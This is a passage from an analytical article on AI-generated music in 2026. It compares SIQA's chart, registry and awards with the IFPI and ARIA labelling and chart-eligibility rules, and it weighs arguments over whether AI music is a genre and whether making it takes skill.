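SIQA calls AI music "a new category of sound", which is a claim about genre, but its own data show music in existing genres. R&B and soul led the submissions in both periods, and gospel nearly doubled its share by mid-year and overtook R&B in the top 10. Hip-hop made up 10.9 per cent of first-quarter submissions but only 1 per cent of chart places, so fans of AI music evidently prefer some genres to others.

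### A registry and a detector

On 10 September SIQA launched a registry of AI songs and an iPhone app that looks songs up in it. SIQA's *Inaugural AI Music Awards Coming to Los Angeles This November* (2026) compares the app to Shazam, which identifies songs from a few seconds of sound. Both use audio fingerprinting, which typically records the strongest frequencies in a clip and when they occur, then searches a database for a recording with the same pattern. If SIQA's app finds a match, it shows the tier registered for that song. It does not test whether the sound came from AI.

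A detector such as Deezer's analyses the sound, so it can flag a song that nobody has declared as AI, including one released that morning. But it can't identify who wrote the lyrics, and it is sometimes wrong. Deezer receives around 95,000 tracks a day that it does not class as AI, so a detector that wrongly flagged one in a thousand human recordings could mislabel nearly a hundred tracks every day.

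SIQA's slogan is "Verified, Not Flagged". The company argues that an artist who registers a song gains a credential, while an artist whose song is flagged by a detector has to defend herself. This is a fair point for creators like Jones, who are open about their methods. But the registry can't expose a creator who wants listeners to think a generated singer is human, because that person won't register. A song with no match in the app could therefore be human or AI. The app will also pass on any false information a creator registers.

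A registry is more useful when its information travels with the song. Venable's *Making AI transparency move through the music value chain* (2026) reports Andreea Gleeson's argument that trust depends on compatible systems that carry a song's history from creation to the listener, not just on better detection. SIQA offers its registry to labels, distributors and streaming services, but its announcement names none that has agreed to use it.

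### The two labels of 10 July

The record industry announced its own labelling system on 10 July. IFPI's *Music community introduces new labelling program to distinguish generative AI* (2026) lists backers including the American record companies' association, three groups representing independent labels, the Grammys and the performers' union SAG-AFTRA. The labels are voluntary and apply to individual tracks. Smithsonian magazine's *AI music is already here* describes the proposed icons, a capital "AI" for AI-Generated and a lower-case "ai" for AI-Assisted.

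IFPI defines a recording as AI-Generated if generative AI made all or "the primary portion" of its creative elements. The Australian Recording Industry Association (ARIA), which compiles Australia's official charts, uses the same definition. ARIA gives three examples, any one of which is enough: a generated lead vocal, a generated key instrumental performance, or music made entirely from a prompt. A recording is AI-Assisted if people substantially created it, sang the lead vocal and played the primary instruments, while AI supplied some of the other expressive elements.

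The July labels do not cover lyrics or composition, so a band could perform a song written entirely by software and not have to label it. IFPI may have chosen this because it represents companies that own recordings, but the result is odd for people who care most about who wrote a song. Apple Music chose in March to include composition. MusicRadar's *We believe labels and distributors must take an active role in reporting* describes its tags for artwork, tracks, compositions and music videos. The AI Musicpreneur adds that record companies and distributors must apply a tag when AI generates a "material portion" of the content. The band's song would therefore need a composition tag on Apple Music.

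### The chart principles

On 29 July, Universal, Sony, Warner and other companies proposed principles for deciding which AI recordings official charts should accept. Independent labels had also agreed to them, Music Week reports. IFPI (2026) began applying the principles the next day to the charts it runs, which cover 28 countries in Latin America, the Middle East, Africa and Southeast Asia. It is working with 24 other national charts, including those of Germany, France, South Korea and Australia.

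The three most important criteria are that the AI service must be "properly authorised and lawful", the recording must be "substantially human made", and it must raise no concern about manipulated streams or chart positions. The recording must also comply with the law, including the law on people's voices and likenesses. Its release must not break the AI service's terms, which would rule out a song from Udio's walled garden. Its makers must tell consumers about the AI wherever the law or an industry labelling standard requires it, so a creator who ignores the voluntary labels could lose a chart place.

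IFPI does not define "substantially human made" in the principles. It sets no percentage and does not say whether a human-written lyric counts towards it. IFPI also leaves unclear what makes a service "properly authorised". A chart compiler could reasonably call Suno's v6 authorised, because Warner has licensed its music to Suno, or unauthorised, because Universal and Sony are suing over it.

Under the principles, chart compilers must exclude a recording if there is "reason to believe" that it fails any of the criteria. A well-founded suspicion can therefore be enough to keep a song out, even without proof. This is understandable for a weekly chart, which can't wait for a court to rule.

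### Josh Fawaz's "Like a Prayer"

Australia was the first country to publish detailed rules under the principles, and a dance version of Madonna's "Like a Prayer" had already made the subject urgent there. Josh Fawaz, a Queensland DJ and producer, released it in 2026. It spent four weeks at number 1 on the national airplay chart and had more than 38 million Spotify streams by mid-July, according to Lochrie (2026), in *Australian DJ Adds AI Credits to Top Charting Song After Backlash*. McGuirk (2026), in *Australia bans AI-generated music*, reports that it reached number 2 in May on ARIA's top 20 singles chart for Australian acts and stayed on that chart for 16 weeks. It peaked at number 67 on the main singles chart, which includes foreign acts.

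Another producer, Mitch Thomas, began questioning Fawaz's methods in May. Thomas heard faults typical of Suno and noted that the sound cut off at around 20,000 hertz. The cut-off is weak evidence by itself because ordinary compressed audio files often have one too. After the national broadcaster, the ABC, investigated the song in July, Fawaz added Spotify credits for AI vocals and AI drums.

Later that month Fawaz posted a video showing how he made some of his vocals. Kennedy (2026), in *Josh Fawaz’s Suno Workflow Reignites Debate Over AI in Hitmaking*, describes him singing badly into a microphone and giving the recording to Suno, which returned a smooth R&B voice with an American accent. Fawaz had told critics, "I use AI as a tool". Kennedy answers that Auto-Tune adjusts the notes in a performance, while Suno used Fawaz's performance as raw material for a new one. Kennedy seems right about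 the tone and accent, but it's unclear from the video how much of Fawaz's timing and phrasing survived, and the video may have been partly a joke.

*Banning AI From The Charts* (Jenke, 2026) reports that by 3 August more people were calling for ARIA to exclude AI music, and ARIA was working through a possible change. ARIA (2026) announced the new rule on 25 August, and it took effect with the chart dated 31 August. The Music Network writes that Fawaz's song largely prompted the decision. ARIA's chief executive, Annabelle Herd, defended the rule at a conference in Brisbane, where she would not name the song but said it had been in the charts "through gritted teeth". IFPI had already listed ARIA among its partners in July, so some change was probably coming even without Fawaz's song.

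### What Australia excludes

ARIA (2026) commits in its revised chart code to excluding recordings that "are not substantially human created", including those whose creative elements came entirely or primarily from AI. Music Business Worldwide's *ARIA blocks AI-generated recordings from Australia’s official charts* gives examples from ARIA's FAQ. A song with a human lead singer and AI backing vocals is eligible, as is one that uses AI mastering, AI drum machines, or AI instrument sounds played by a person. A recording with an AI-generated lead vocal or key instrumental part is ineligible, even if a person mixes it.

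ARIA seems to have gone further than the July labels on songwriting. McGuirk quotes its requirement that "humans wrote the song" and performed the lead vocal and primary instruments. But ARIA also said it would apply the July definitions, which don't cover composition. A song written by software and performed by a band would fail that requirement but might qualify under the July definitions, and ARIA may have to decide which rule applies when someone submits one.

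On licensing, ARIA did not go as far as IFPI's principles. McGuirk reports that eligible music must come from legal AI services, but Music Business Worldwide explains that ARIA has not yet applied that test to its charts, only to its annual awards, because licensing is changing quickly. Herd nevertheless defended the chart rule partly by objecting to "unlicensed AI output". The rule only loosely matches that objection, because in practice it protects human performance more than the owners of training data. It excludes a recording with a lead vocal generated by a fully licensed system, but allows one with backing vocals generated by an unlicensed system unless ARIA finds that the recording breaks copyright law.

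### Declarations and appeals

ARIA relies on the people who submit recordings to declare any use of generative AI. Interspace Music's *ARIA Starts Excluding AI-Generated Tracks on 31 August* (2026) quotes ARIA's answer to how it will identify AI-generated songs: "You tell us." If someone raises a credible concern, ARIA contacts the rights holder. It can then refuse or remove the song, change past chart positions, withdraw gold and platinum certifications and ask for the return of a number 1 award. It judges albums track by track. If musicians replace the generated parts and release the song again, ARIA treats it as a new recording with no chart history.

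The supplier of an excluded song can ask ARIA's charts department for a ruling and then dispute it. An ARIA executive from outside the department sends both sides' arguments and a recommendation to a committee of senior executives from ARIA's member companies, who have up to 48 hours to answer. A member who does not reply counts as agreeing with the recommendation. The committee passes its majority view to ARIA's board, whose decision is final. Committee members can't vote on disputes brought by their own companies, and board members can't take part if their companies are affiliated with the song.

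These safeguards don't remove the conflict of interest, because an executive from a rival company may gain when a song leaves the chart. The board also includes representatives of artists and independent labels, according to Music Business Worldwide. A more serious weakness is that disputes and decisions stay confidential unless ARIA agrees to release them. If the committee decided that a generated guitar part was not "key", other musicians might never learn why. Interspace advises creators to keep dated project files, separate tracks and recorded takes as evidence, which is sensible but won't help them predict how ARIA will rule.

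### The same song under both systems

Suppose a songwriter writes all the words of a ballad, and Suno makes the music and the lead vocal. SIQA classes the song as AI-Assisted because a person filled the core role of songwriter. But it is AI-Generated by ARIA's definition because software sang the lead, so it can't enter the Australian charts. The table compares this case with five others.

| How the song came about | SIQA's tier | July label, as defined by IFPI and ARIA | ARIA charts |
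|---|---|---|---|
| Person writes the words, software makes the music and lead vocal | AI-Assisted | AI-Generated | Ineligible |
| Person sings over a fully generated backing | AI-Assisted | AI-Generated, because the key instruments are generated | Ineligible |
| Clone of the artist's own voice sings the lead | Human + AI Hybrid | AI-Generated | Ineligible, with no stated exception |
| Software writes the song, people sing and play it | AI-Assisted | None, because the labels omit composition | Apparently ineligible, because people must have written the song |
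| People write, sing and play, software adds backing vocals | AI-Assisted, if AI's part is significant enough | AI-Assisted | Eligible |
| One-line prompt, first result released | Fully AI-Generated | AI-Generated | Ineligible |

The two systems' results differ mainly because SIQA classifies the whole song, while the July labels cover only the recording. A human lyric can therefore change SIQA's classification but not the label. Of 717 songs submitted to SIQA in March, 66.2 per cent used AI to generate vocals. If most of those were lead vocals, well over half the songs would be AI-Generated by IFPI's definition, compared with the 19.2 per cent that SIQA classified as Fully AI-Generated in the first quarter. Listeners could also see the same song correctly described as "AI-Assisted" in SIQA's app and "AI-Generated" on a streaming service.

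SIQA's definition is better for telling whether a person contributed anything substantial, and IFPI's is better for telling whether a human is singing. But IFPI's definition is harsh on some musicians, because a singer who writes her own melody and sings every word over a generated band gets the same label as someone who typed a one-line prompt. ARIA presumably reasons that the players matter too, since a generated band replaces musicians the singer might have hired.

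Cloned voices are the hardest of these cases. Imogen Heap, a Grammy-winning musician, trained a voice model on recordings from throughout her career and spent hundreds of hours refining its output. Her song "Aftercare" reached number 76 on SIQA's chart as a Hybrid. If the lead vocal comes from the model, the song is AI-Generated under ARIA's definition, although Heap copied nobody else's voice. An exception for artists like her would be fair in that respect, but ARIA would need to verify whose recordings had trained the model. It would also have to accept a vocal that nobody performed, which its rule is meant to exclude.

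### Other charts and platforms

IFPI's list includes no American or British chart. Both Billboard and Britain's Official Charts Company counted "Like a Prayer", which reached number 4 on Billboard's Hot Dance/Electronic Songs and number 63 on the British singles chart. Billboard has been testing AI detection with the data company Luminate, according to TechRepublic's *ARIA Bans Fully AI-Generated Songs From Australian Music Charts* (2026). Billboard could use a detector to label AI songs or count them separately, so the tests do not necessarily mean it plans to exclude them.

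"Jag vet, du är inte min", by an AI act called Jacub, got more than six million Spotify streams and reached number 1 on Spotify's Swedish chart. After journalists revealed how the song was made, the Swedish branch of IFPI barred it from Sweden's official chart. IFPI had not yet published any principles at that point. The song reached number 2 on SIQA's chart.

Bandcamp, where fans buy music directly from artists, went further than any chart in January 2026 by banning music made wholly or substantially with AI. Most distributors and streaming services have preferred disclosure to a ban. Spotify urges artists to declare AI in their credits. DistroKid, which delivered about three-quarters of SIQA's first-quarter songs to streaming services, accepts AI music if the creator declares it. CD Baby rejects AI-generated music, yet it delivered 2.1 per cent of those songs, or about 30. Either it accepts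 songs with enough human work in them or some creators got past its rule.

### Does a separate chart give AI music standing?

SIQA's supporters argue that AI songs need a chart designed for them. On an ordinary chart, an AI act attracts attention mostly because people think it shouldn't be there. On SIQA's chart, everyone has declared AI use, so creators can compete without that dispute. Wieduwilt adds that a top 100 ranks songs from a practically endless supply. This helps listeners, although getting onto the chart isn't a severe test, since it has 100 places and receives about 87 new submissions a week. Entry is harder than those numbers suggest because older songs also compete for places. A long run near the top means more than a place at number 90.

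The record companies argue that charts are more than a tally, and IFPI's chief executive, Victoria Oakley, says they "celebrate human artistry and endeavour". A chart place brings publicity, and places are limited. In each of the 16 weeks that "Like a Prayer" spent in the Australian artists' top 20, it pushed another Australian act down to 21st. This loss of recognition is much easier to establish than most of the income losses that people attribute to AI music.

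The best objection comes from ARIA's own stated purpose for its charts, "to accurately report on music consumption in Australia". ARIA already excludes free copies, bulk purchases and albums that people had to buy to get a concert ticket, which makes the chart more accurate because those sales are weak evidence of what people want to hear. But removing a song that millions of people chose to play makes it less accurate. ARIA can reasonably publish a chart of human recordings, but Herd's promise that it will "always remain a transparent measurement of the music Australia consumes" no longer quite describes the chart.

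Whether a separate chart helps AI music depends on whether songs on it can also enter the main charts. A country album can appear on ARIA's country chart and its main albums chart in the same week, and an animated film can compete for the Academy Award for Best Picture. Similarly, a song on SIQA's chart may enter any other chart that will accept it. ARIA bars ineligible songs from all its charts and has no AI chart. Jacub placed second among AI acts but was excluded from Sweden's official chart. SIQA did not cause that exclusion, but other compilers can easily point to its chart when creators complain that they have nowhere to go.

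Exclusion has cost AI acts little money so far. An ineligible song can still earn royalties and radio stations can still play it, as Catherine Strong, a sociologist of popular music, points out in Information Age's *ARIA bans AI-generated music from Australian charts*. The Music's *Australian Commercial Radio On AI Music* reports that after Fawaz admitted using AI, the three main commercial pop networks kept the song at number 3 on that week's airplay chart.

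Both sides have a commercial interest. ARIA's members sell recordings that compete with AI songs, and SIQA's business depends on people treating AI music as a category. Warner has ties to both sides. One of its artists held number 1 on SIQA's chart for 14 weeks in a row, and it also backed the principles that would keep many AI songs off the main charts. Warner can profit from AI music whether or not the official charts accept it.

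SIQA and ARIA both depend on creators to say how they made their songs, but disclosure gets a song onto SIQA's chart and can get it removed from ARIA's. ARIA could easily exclude Jones, who has explained her methods on television, while a creator who claimed that a generated singer was human could stay on the chart until someone raised a credible doubt.

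## November 2026: the ceremony and its arguments

Xania Monet, the act Telisha Jones creates with Suno, won more prizes than any other at SIQA's ceremony in Los Angeles on 13 November. Jones's openness about using Suno, which would keep her songs off the Australian charts, did her no harm at the awards. The ceremony gave AI music its own award class, but the people on stage also wanted recognition as artists, and one of them wanted Monet back on ordinary radio.

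### The winners

SIQA presented 26 awards, 20 on stage at The Mayan, a historic concert hall and nightclub, and six at a summit the day before, according to Lawrence, who writes the AI music newsletter Zinstrel. Viply's *Erste AI Music Awards in Los Angeles* (2026), a German preview, lists 25 categories and 72 competing acts. The totals agree if the 26th award was the honorary one, which went to will.i.am of the Black Eyed Peas.

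| Type of prize | Main winners |
|---|---|
| Overall | Xania Monet: Artist of the Year, Song of the Year ("How Was I Supposed to Know?") and Album of the Year (*Unfolded*) |
| R&B | Xania Monet (artist); Olivia B Moore, "Love Notes" (song) |
| Hip-hop | Slime Dot (artist, and song for "Big Slime") |
| Country | Ava Bently (artist, and song for "Back to Tennessee") |
| Gospel | Aria Blu (artist); Sheena Taylor, "I Denounce You Satan" (song) |
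| Rock and alternative | Rebel Redeemed 316 (artist) |
| Role or format | DJ Shawn Q (producer); DJ Shawn Q and J. Frequency, "No Chains Left" (collaboration); Solomon Ray, "Seated" (video) |
| Share of AI | The Second Voice, "Let Me Be" (AI-Assisted); Aries Ivory, "Influence" (Human+AI Hybrid) |
| Honorary | will.i.am (Visionary Award) |

Richwine and Ross, reporting for Reuters, list the album prize among Friday's awards, while Lawrence places it at Thursday's summit. Lawrence is probably right, because he separates the two days and gives the number of awards for each.

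The show had a rough first night. Rain forced the red carpet indoors, videos started without sound, and one presenter wasn't in the room when the announcement came. At the end, the closing music started during Jones's speech for Song of the Year, and almost nobody could hear her.

### People beside generated voices

A generated singer can't walk on stage, so each creator had to decide what a person should do while the voice played. Moore opened with a poem and spoke over "Love Notes" rather than singing or miming it, while a dancer acted out the song. She also handed out handwritten love notes. Eric Bellinger, an R&B singer-songwriter, sang live on "Influence" while another performer played Aries Ivory, the AI act Bellinger created. John Victor sang in front of a video of his AI act, Chaisen Hale.

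Lawrence admired Moore for putting herself into the music "without cosplaying as her AI persona", and thought the dancers were the high point of the show. The performances partly address the complaint that an AI act gives an audience nobody to watch. They are weaker evidence that making the recording takes artistry, because people recited poems, danced and sang long before AI could generate songs.

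### Who voted and who stood to gain

AI artists chose the winners by vote. Voters needed a verified entry in SIQA's registry and couldn't vote for their own work. The Grammys also rely on a vote of peers.

If AI music is an art form, its practitioners should broadly agree on what good work is, and Monet's prizes suggest some agreement. But the voters presumably knew whose songs they were judging, and Monet was already famous, so they may have been rewarding success more than quality. Moore did beat Monet for best R&B song, so they didn't always follow fame. A vote in which members heard the songs without the artists' names would better test whether they agree on quality.

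Barring people from voting for themselves doesn't stop two nominees in different categories from voting for each other. All the voters also gain if the public takes AI music seriously, so they have a reason to prefer a winner outsiders have heard of.

The organiser, SIQA, had its own interests in the awards. It calls itself a "data and verification platform", and in September it announced the awards together with its registry and app. Only registered artists could vote, so the awards gave creators a reason to register. A fuller registry is more useful to the labels and streaming services that SIQA hopes will consult it. The venture capital firm 1517 Fund backs SIQA. One of the sponsors, Deepgram, sells voice technology to businesses.

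Hallwood Media, which signed Monet, also represents will.i.am. Monet's manager, Romel Murphy, was listed as a speaker at the summit and presented a prize at the ceremony. None of this shows that anyone influenced the result, and Monet's chart record would have made her a favourite anyway. But in a field this small, it is hard to find judges and organisers with nothing to gain.

### Earlier AI music contests

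Richwine and Ross call the event the first AI Music Awards ceremony in the United States. This is accurate for SIQA's own awards, but people had been giving prizes for AI music since 2020.

The AI Song Contest held its first edition that year in Hilversum, the Netherlands. Its sixth, in 2025, had 29 entries and a live final in Amsterdam, according to ESCXTRA's *Genealogy from Brazil win the AI Song Contest 2025 in Amsterdam* (2025). A Brazilian father and son won.

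The Future Sound Awards followed in 2025, founded by the World AI Creator Awards, a venture of the subscription platform Fanvue. MusicRadar's *And the award for best AI song of the year goes to…* quotes the organisers calling them "the first global, mainstream awards" for AI music, a claim that depends heavily on the word "mainstream". The first winner was Scott Templeman, a producer from Washington, D.C., who received $7,000 for an R&B ballad composed and produced entirely with AI.

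| | AI Song Contest, 2025 | Future Sound Awards, 2025 | AI Music Awards, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | A jury and the public, half each | Judges, with their scores combined with listening figures | Verified artists in SIQA's registry |
| Conditions | Entrants had to use AI and describe how they used it | Entrants used the TwoShot system, which screened for copyrighted material | Voters could not choose their own work |
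| Main prizes | One overall winner | Three winners sharing $10,000 | 25 categories and an honorary award |

SIQA's awards were new mainly in their scale and format. They resembled the Grammys, with artist, album and genre prizes and a vote of peers, while the earlier events were song competitions. One advantage of the older AI Song Contest is that entrants must explain how they used AI and data (Eurovision Ireland, *AI Song Contest*, 2025), so its jury has some information about what people did as well as how the song sounds.

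By contrast, MusicRadar's *I wanted a song Whitney Houston would be proud to sing* quotes a Future Sound Awards judge, Fanvue's head of AI, who was drawn to songs where "it was almost impossible to tell if AI was used". That criterion is sensible for finding a convincing record, but it makes AI music hard to defend as a genre. If nobody could recognise the best AI song as AI, listeners have no new sound to look for.

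### "The human behind it is real"

Drake Murphy, a music producer, told the audience in Los Angeles that everybody "calls AI fake" but "the human behind it is real". He seems to be arguing that AI songs are not fake because a song is fake only if no real person is behind it, and real people are behind AI songs.

There is a person behind every AI act, even Sienna Rose. But people also call a performance fake when the person behind it didn't do what the audience believes they did. Milli Vanilli's records had real people behind them, including the ones who actually sang. So we need to know what the person behind an AI act contributed, not just that they exist.

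Drake Murphy made his claim while presenting the award for best AI hip-hop song, and it is hard to check for the winner, Slime Dot. Slime Dot accepted the award as an avatar in a pre-recorded video, and nobody has publicly named the creator. Viply reports that GQ South Africa wrote about Slime Dot as a real artist in May 2026, then added a note that the act was a digital avatar whose human creator wished to stay anonymous. Drake Murphy is right that there is a human, but the public can't tell whether that person wrote the words, sang a melody into the software or typed a single line.

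He could reply that artists have always used personas. Novelists publish under false names, and a songwriter can express a real feeling through an invented character. Slime Dot even makes a theme of it, with a song called "No Soul" and the recurring line "Nothing is real". A persona doesn't deceive listeners who know it is one, so this is a good defence of Monet, whose creator gives interviews about the death that inspired her best-known song. It also covers Slime Dot, at least since the correction in GQ, but not a creator who wants listeners to think that a generated singer is human.

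### Does it take skill?

J. Frequency told Reuters that much of what AI creators do behind the scenes is "hard work, contrary to popular belief". Others at the ceremony described hours of prompting. This supports calling AI creators artists only if a good AI song takes a lot of work, the work takes skill, and people who use such skill to make songs are artists.

The first step is easy to believe, since just listening to 40 versions of a three-minute song takes two hours. But effort doesn't prove skill, so the second step needs separate evidence.

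Some of the best evidence comes from the first AI Song Contest. In *AI Song Contest*, Huang, Koops and colleagues (2020) surveyed its 13 teams, 61 people in all. A few teams began with models that generated a whole song at once, but gave up on them because they couldn't control them or get professional results. The vast majority used separate models for lyrics, melody, drums and other parts, then chose among the results and fitted them together.

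The teams had to sort through a great deal of generated material. One generated more than 450 melodies and bass lines, narrowed them down with software trained to recognise catchy tunes, and gave the remaining ones to an artist. Another generated 10,000 lines of death metal lyrics. Several teams found the process painstaking, though one enjoyed the "firehose" of material.

Some of what the teams learned was particular to AI. One participant who wanted a rising melody found that it helped to give the model a rising phrase to continue. Others retrained a language model on a small set of lyrics to change its mood. These techniques support the idea that AI music is a medium with its own skills. But a lot of the work was ordinary musicianship. One team's model produced something like babbling after training on unaccompanied vocals. A musician wrote down whatever sounded like words, sang them,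 and spent a day developing them into a song. Teams with professional musicians often generated only the lyrics and melodic lines, so that the musicians could arrange the song in their own style.

Text-to-song systems now do most of the assembling for their users. *Data-Driven Analysis of Text-Conditioned AI-Generated Music* (2025) describes a button in Udio that filled in a random prompt and an option to have the lyrics written automatically. Users who wanted more control could write their own lyrics and put instructions between the lines in square brackets. Some creators do the hard work that J. Frequency described, but the software doesn't require it.

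People who do take trouble seem to generate many versions and refine their instructions as they go. In *VidTune* (2026), participants choosing soundtracks for videos generated an average of 15 tracks each and kept going after they had picked a favourite. They learned to add limits such as "no strings". One listened to every track from the beginning to avoid missing a good one. This is careful work, but anyone can quickly learn to type "no strings". Judging whether music suits a video is also easier than judging whether a song is good in its own right.

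Songwriters have been less enthusiastic about whole-song generation. Those interviewed for *Amuse* (2024) mostly welcomed small suggestions, which one compared to having someone alongside to propose the next two bars. The same songwriter felt that generating an entire track "takes the joy of songwriting from me". Four of the lyric writers in *CoLyricist* (2026) had tried Suno, but none could fit it into their creative process because it produced only a result, without the intermediate steps. They thought it might be useful for commercial or background music.

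Their complaint weakens the claim that prompting is a rich craft, since skilled people found too little in it to do. But it isn't decisive, because only a few had tried Suno, and the edits in v6 might suit them better. They also wanted to keep control of the steps that Jones, who comes to music as a poet, leaves to the software.

A trained composer can do a lot with the same tools. *I made this (sort of)*, a composer's first-person account from 2025, describes using Suno to set the text of Ernst Toch's *Geographical Fugue*, a piece for speaking voices, and keeping 22 of the resulting audio files as raw material for a new composition. Choosing and reworking them clearly took skill, but the composer was still uneasy enough about claiming the music to put "sort of" in the title and "fraudulence" in the subtitle.

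These studies make it likely that some people are better than others at making AI songs, but they don't separate skill with AI from the musical judgement a producer or composer would bring to any tool. A blind comparison of experienced AI creators with equally musical people who are new to AI could separate the two, but nobody seems to have published one.

Shamielle Alston describes a more practical difficulty for award organisers in Hypebot's *What Should Music Awards Recognize in the Age of AI?* (2026). Alston founded the Academy of Emerging Music Arts & Sciences, which is setting up the Ellison Awards. She argues that as software gets better at producing polished records, polish becomes weaker evidence of what a person contributed. She would ask who had the idea, who made the important decisions, who revised the song and who can explain why it sounds as it does. The last question is too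 strict, because plenty of good songwriters can't explain their own songs. But a jury would learn much more about a creator's skill from drafts and rejected takes than from the finished recording.

### Stories without musical training

Many nominees told Reuters that they had stories to tell but not all the skills to put them to music, and that AI supplied what they lacked. They hoped the awards would show people the humans behind the songs. Their implicit argument is that people without musical training may still have something worth hearing, and that the songs they make with AI deserve a hearing on the same terms as anyone else's.

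In the World AI Creator Awards' *The Grammys for AI Music* (2025), the German creator Butterbro had already made this argument, saying AI helps artists to release ideas that "might otherwise never leave their notebooks". The Los Angeles ceremony had an unusually strong example in Ava Bently, to whom the objection that people should simply practise more hardly applies. According to Viply, the woman behind the act had made music since childhood until an operation in 2017 permanently damaged her vocal cords. She learned to speak again but never recovered her singing voice. She returned to music through writing, and now uses AI to set her words to music and sing them.

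AI may help people with other disabilities too. *From Daily Song to Daily Self* (2026) presents SoulNote, a songwriting program for deaf and hard-of-hearing people. In one example, a fictional user named Lora tells a chatbot about a singing test that made her anxious. The chatbot asks her for an image, drafts lyrics from her answer and lets her revise them before they discuss the music. Lora supplies the experience and the image, but the software writes the first draft of the words as well as the tune. Jones and Bently, who write their own words, therefore contribute considerably more to their songs than Lora does to hers.

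Access to the software also doesn't guarantee control over the result. Deaf and hard-of-hearing participants in *VidTune* had trouble judging the tracks they generated. One wondered whether a track sounded like reggae, and couldn't trust it without an artist's name or other people's comments. AI removed the difficulty of making music for these users, but they still found it hard to choose the music, which is where many creators say their artistry lies.

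A critic can accept all this and still ask why it should lead to a prize, since a good reason to let someone make a song isn't automatically a reason to call it the best song of the year. The nominees can reply that they want people to judge their songs and not dismiss them unheard, a modest request that doesn't depend on AI music being a genre. The critic might add that people with words and no tune have always been able to find a composer. The nominees have a fair answer to that too, because composers, singers and studios cost money, and a poet in Mississippi may not know a composer.

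It doesn't clearly call for separate awards either. MusicRadar mockingly compares prizes for AI music to a sports event for athletes who take performance-enhancing drugs. Supporters might prefer a comparison with Paralympic sport, which groups competitors by impairment to make competition fair. SIQA's awards fit neither comparison well, because SIQA doesn't ask why someone used AI. Bently lost her singing voice, but she competes in the same award class as people who can sing and chose not to.

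### Should radio stations overrule listeners?

While presenting, Romel Murphy complained about iHeartRadio, which he said had pulled Monet from its stations because she is AI. He asked whether the company was going to "gate-keep what fans and what people are listening to". He was arguing that listeners had shown they wanted to hear Monet and that a broadcaster should serve its listeners, so iHeartRadio was wrong to remove her.

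Radio stations, however, routinely choose what to play and reject most of the songs that labels send them. People can hear Monet without iHeart, on the major streaming services that still accept her. The company may also have judged that more of its listeners would value a promise of human voices than would miss one singer. SIQA also acts as a gatekeeper by barring cloned voices of real public figures from its charts, and presumably few people at the ceremony wanted to drop that rule.

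Romel Murphy's better point is that stations usually drop a song when listeners tire of it, while iHeart's rule applies to any synthetic singer, however popular. But the claim that AI music is a new genre weakens the case for putting Monet back on the radio, because stations also make blanket choices about genre. A country station won't play techno even if its listeners like some of it, and iHeart could decline to play AI music in the same way. The case is stronger if Monet's songs are R&B, because an R&B station would then be rejecting them for something other than their style.

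### Did music ever have rules?

Bellinger made the broadest argument of the night when he accepted the prize for Best Human+AI Hybrid Song. He said he didn't think there were any rules for making music before AI, and added, "I don't think the rules should start right now". By that reasoning, people should be free to use AI in music as they like.

Taken literally, the premise is false. Producers need licences for recognisable samples, singers need them to release covers, and union contracts govern many recording sessions. Bellinger more likely meant that nobody tells musicians which instruments or methods count as music, and he is right about that. The rules on samples and covers protect other people's work and don't set limits on style.

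Musicians can be free to make a song however they like without having a right to enter it in every contest. Prizes need rules about who can compete, including the one Bellinger was accepting. If the awards defined "Hybrid" as SIQA's charts do, a song with a wholly invented voice couldn't have won. His argument is a good reply to people who want to stop musicians from using AI, but a weak one to the Grammys or ARIA, which only decide what they will honour or count.

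### Prizes borrowed from existing genres

Nine of the 17 competitive prizes listed above are for R&B, hip-hop, country, gospel or rock. Only two depend on how people and software shared the work. Voters choosing the best AI country song presumably have to ask what makes a good country song, which has little to do with AI.

A defender could point to the Dove Awards for Christian music, which also have prizes for rap and rock. Christian music is still a recognisable genre because its songs share a message and an audience. The winners in Los Angeles had a good deal in common too, but much of it was religion. DJ Shawn Q gave glory to God, Aria Blu ended her speech with a prayer, and Rebel Redeemed 316 spoke of writing about addiction and redemption. On SIQA's charts in the first quarter, gospel songs made up 8.7 per cent of submissions but 21.2 per cent of chart places. These creators share a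 message that already has a genre, and they use AI to make music for it.

The borrowed categories also invite comparison with human performers. Viply judges Monet as an R&B singer, describing the sound as smooth and not very distinctive, and asks whether AI stars are a fascinating new art form or mainly a clever business model. Anyone who thinks that judgement unfair would have to say what else people should listen for in an AI song.

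Awards for an art form can help with this by singling out its particular skills. The Academy Awards honour cinematography and film editing, which a stage play doesn't need. Radio FG's *IA : les artistes ont désormais leur cérémonie* jokes that the AI Music Awards should have prizes for theft of the year, swindled voice of the year and most talented prompt. The last idea has merit, even though the station meant it as a joke. Unlike another R&B prize, a prize for prompting or for the best revision of a generated song would make voters say what skill with AI consists of.

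Radio FG then suggests, more seriously, that a good ceremony should consider how much a person contributed, whether the software's training respected musicians' rights, and whether the public knows what it is hearing. SIQA's tiers and registry address human contribution and public disclosure, to the extent that creators tell the truth. Concerns about training evidently didn't deter voters, who gave the top prizes to songs made with Suno, which Universal and Sony are still suing.

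### Separate prizes or a place in the ordinary ones

J. Frequency also told Reuters that "art is art", and that AI music is "just another expression of that". If so, an AI R&B song should compete with every other R&B song, and a separate ceremony looks unnecessary. People who call AI music a new genre have a reason to want separate prizes, but they can't also complain that AI songs are treated differently at ordinary awards. Speakers in Los Angeles made both claims on the same evening.

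The two are compatible if separate prizes are a step towards the ordinary ones. Rebel Redeemed 316 seemed to see them that way, and thanked SIQA for its work "to legitimize this space". Rap is an encouraging but imperfect precedent. The Recording Academy gave its first rap Grammy in 1989 but didn't televise the award, so the winners, DJ Jazzy Jeff & the Fresh Prince, stayed away. Ten years later Lauryn Hill won Album of the Year with a record that drew heavily on hip-hop. But rappers always met the Academy's entry rules and only had to win over its voters. Monet can't enter the performance categories because nobody sang the songs, and would remain ineligible even after winning AI awards unless the Academy changed its rule.

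Alston prefers to include AI music in a wider contest. The Ellison Awards are for emerging musicians in all genres and include AI work that a person has directed, and Alston doesn't want them to become known as "AI music awards". This approach fits J. Frequency's remark better than SIQA's ceremony does. It also means AI creators would have to win against people who play and sing.

Songwriters who use AI can already compete for some conventional music prizes. Jones could enter a lyric for Song of the Year at the Grammys and the finished recording at SIQA's awards. Grammy voters would judge her as a writer, while SIQA's voters, who named Monet Artist of the Year, were also honouring vocals that Jones chose but did not sing.
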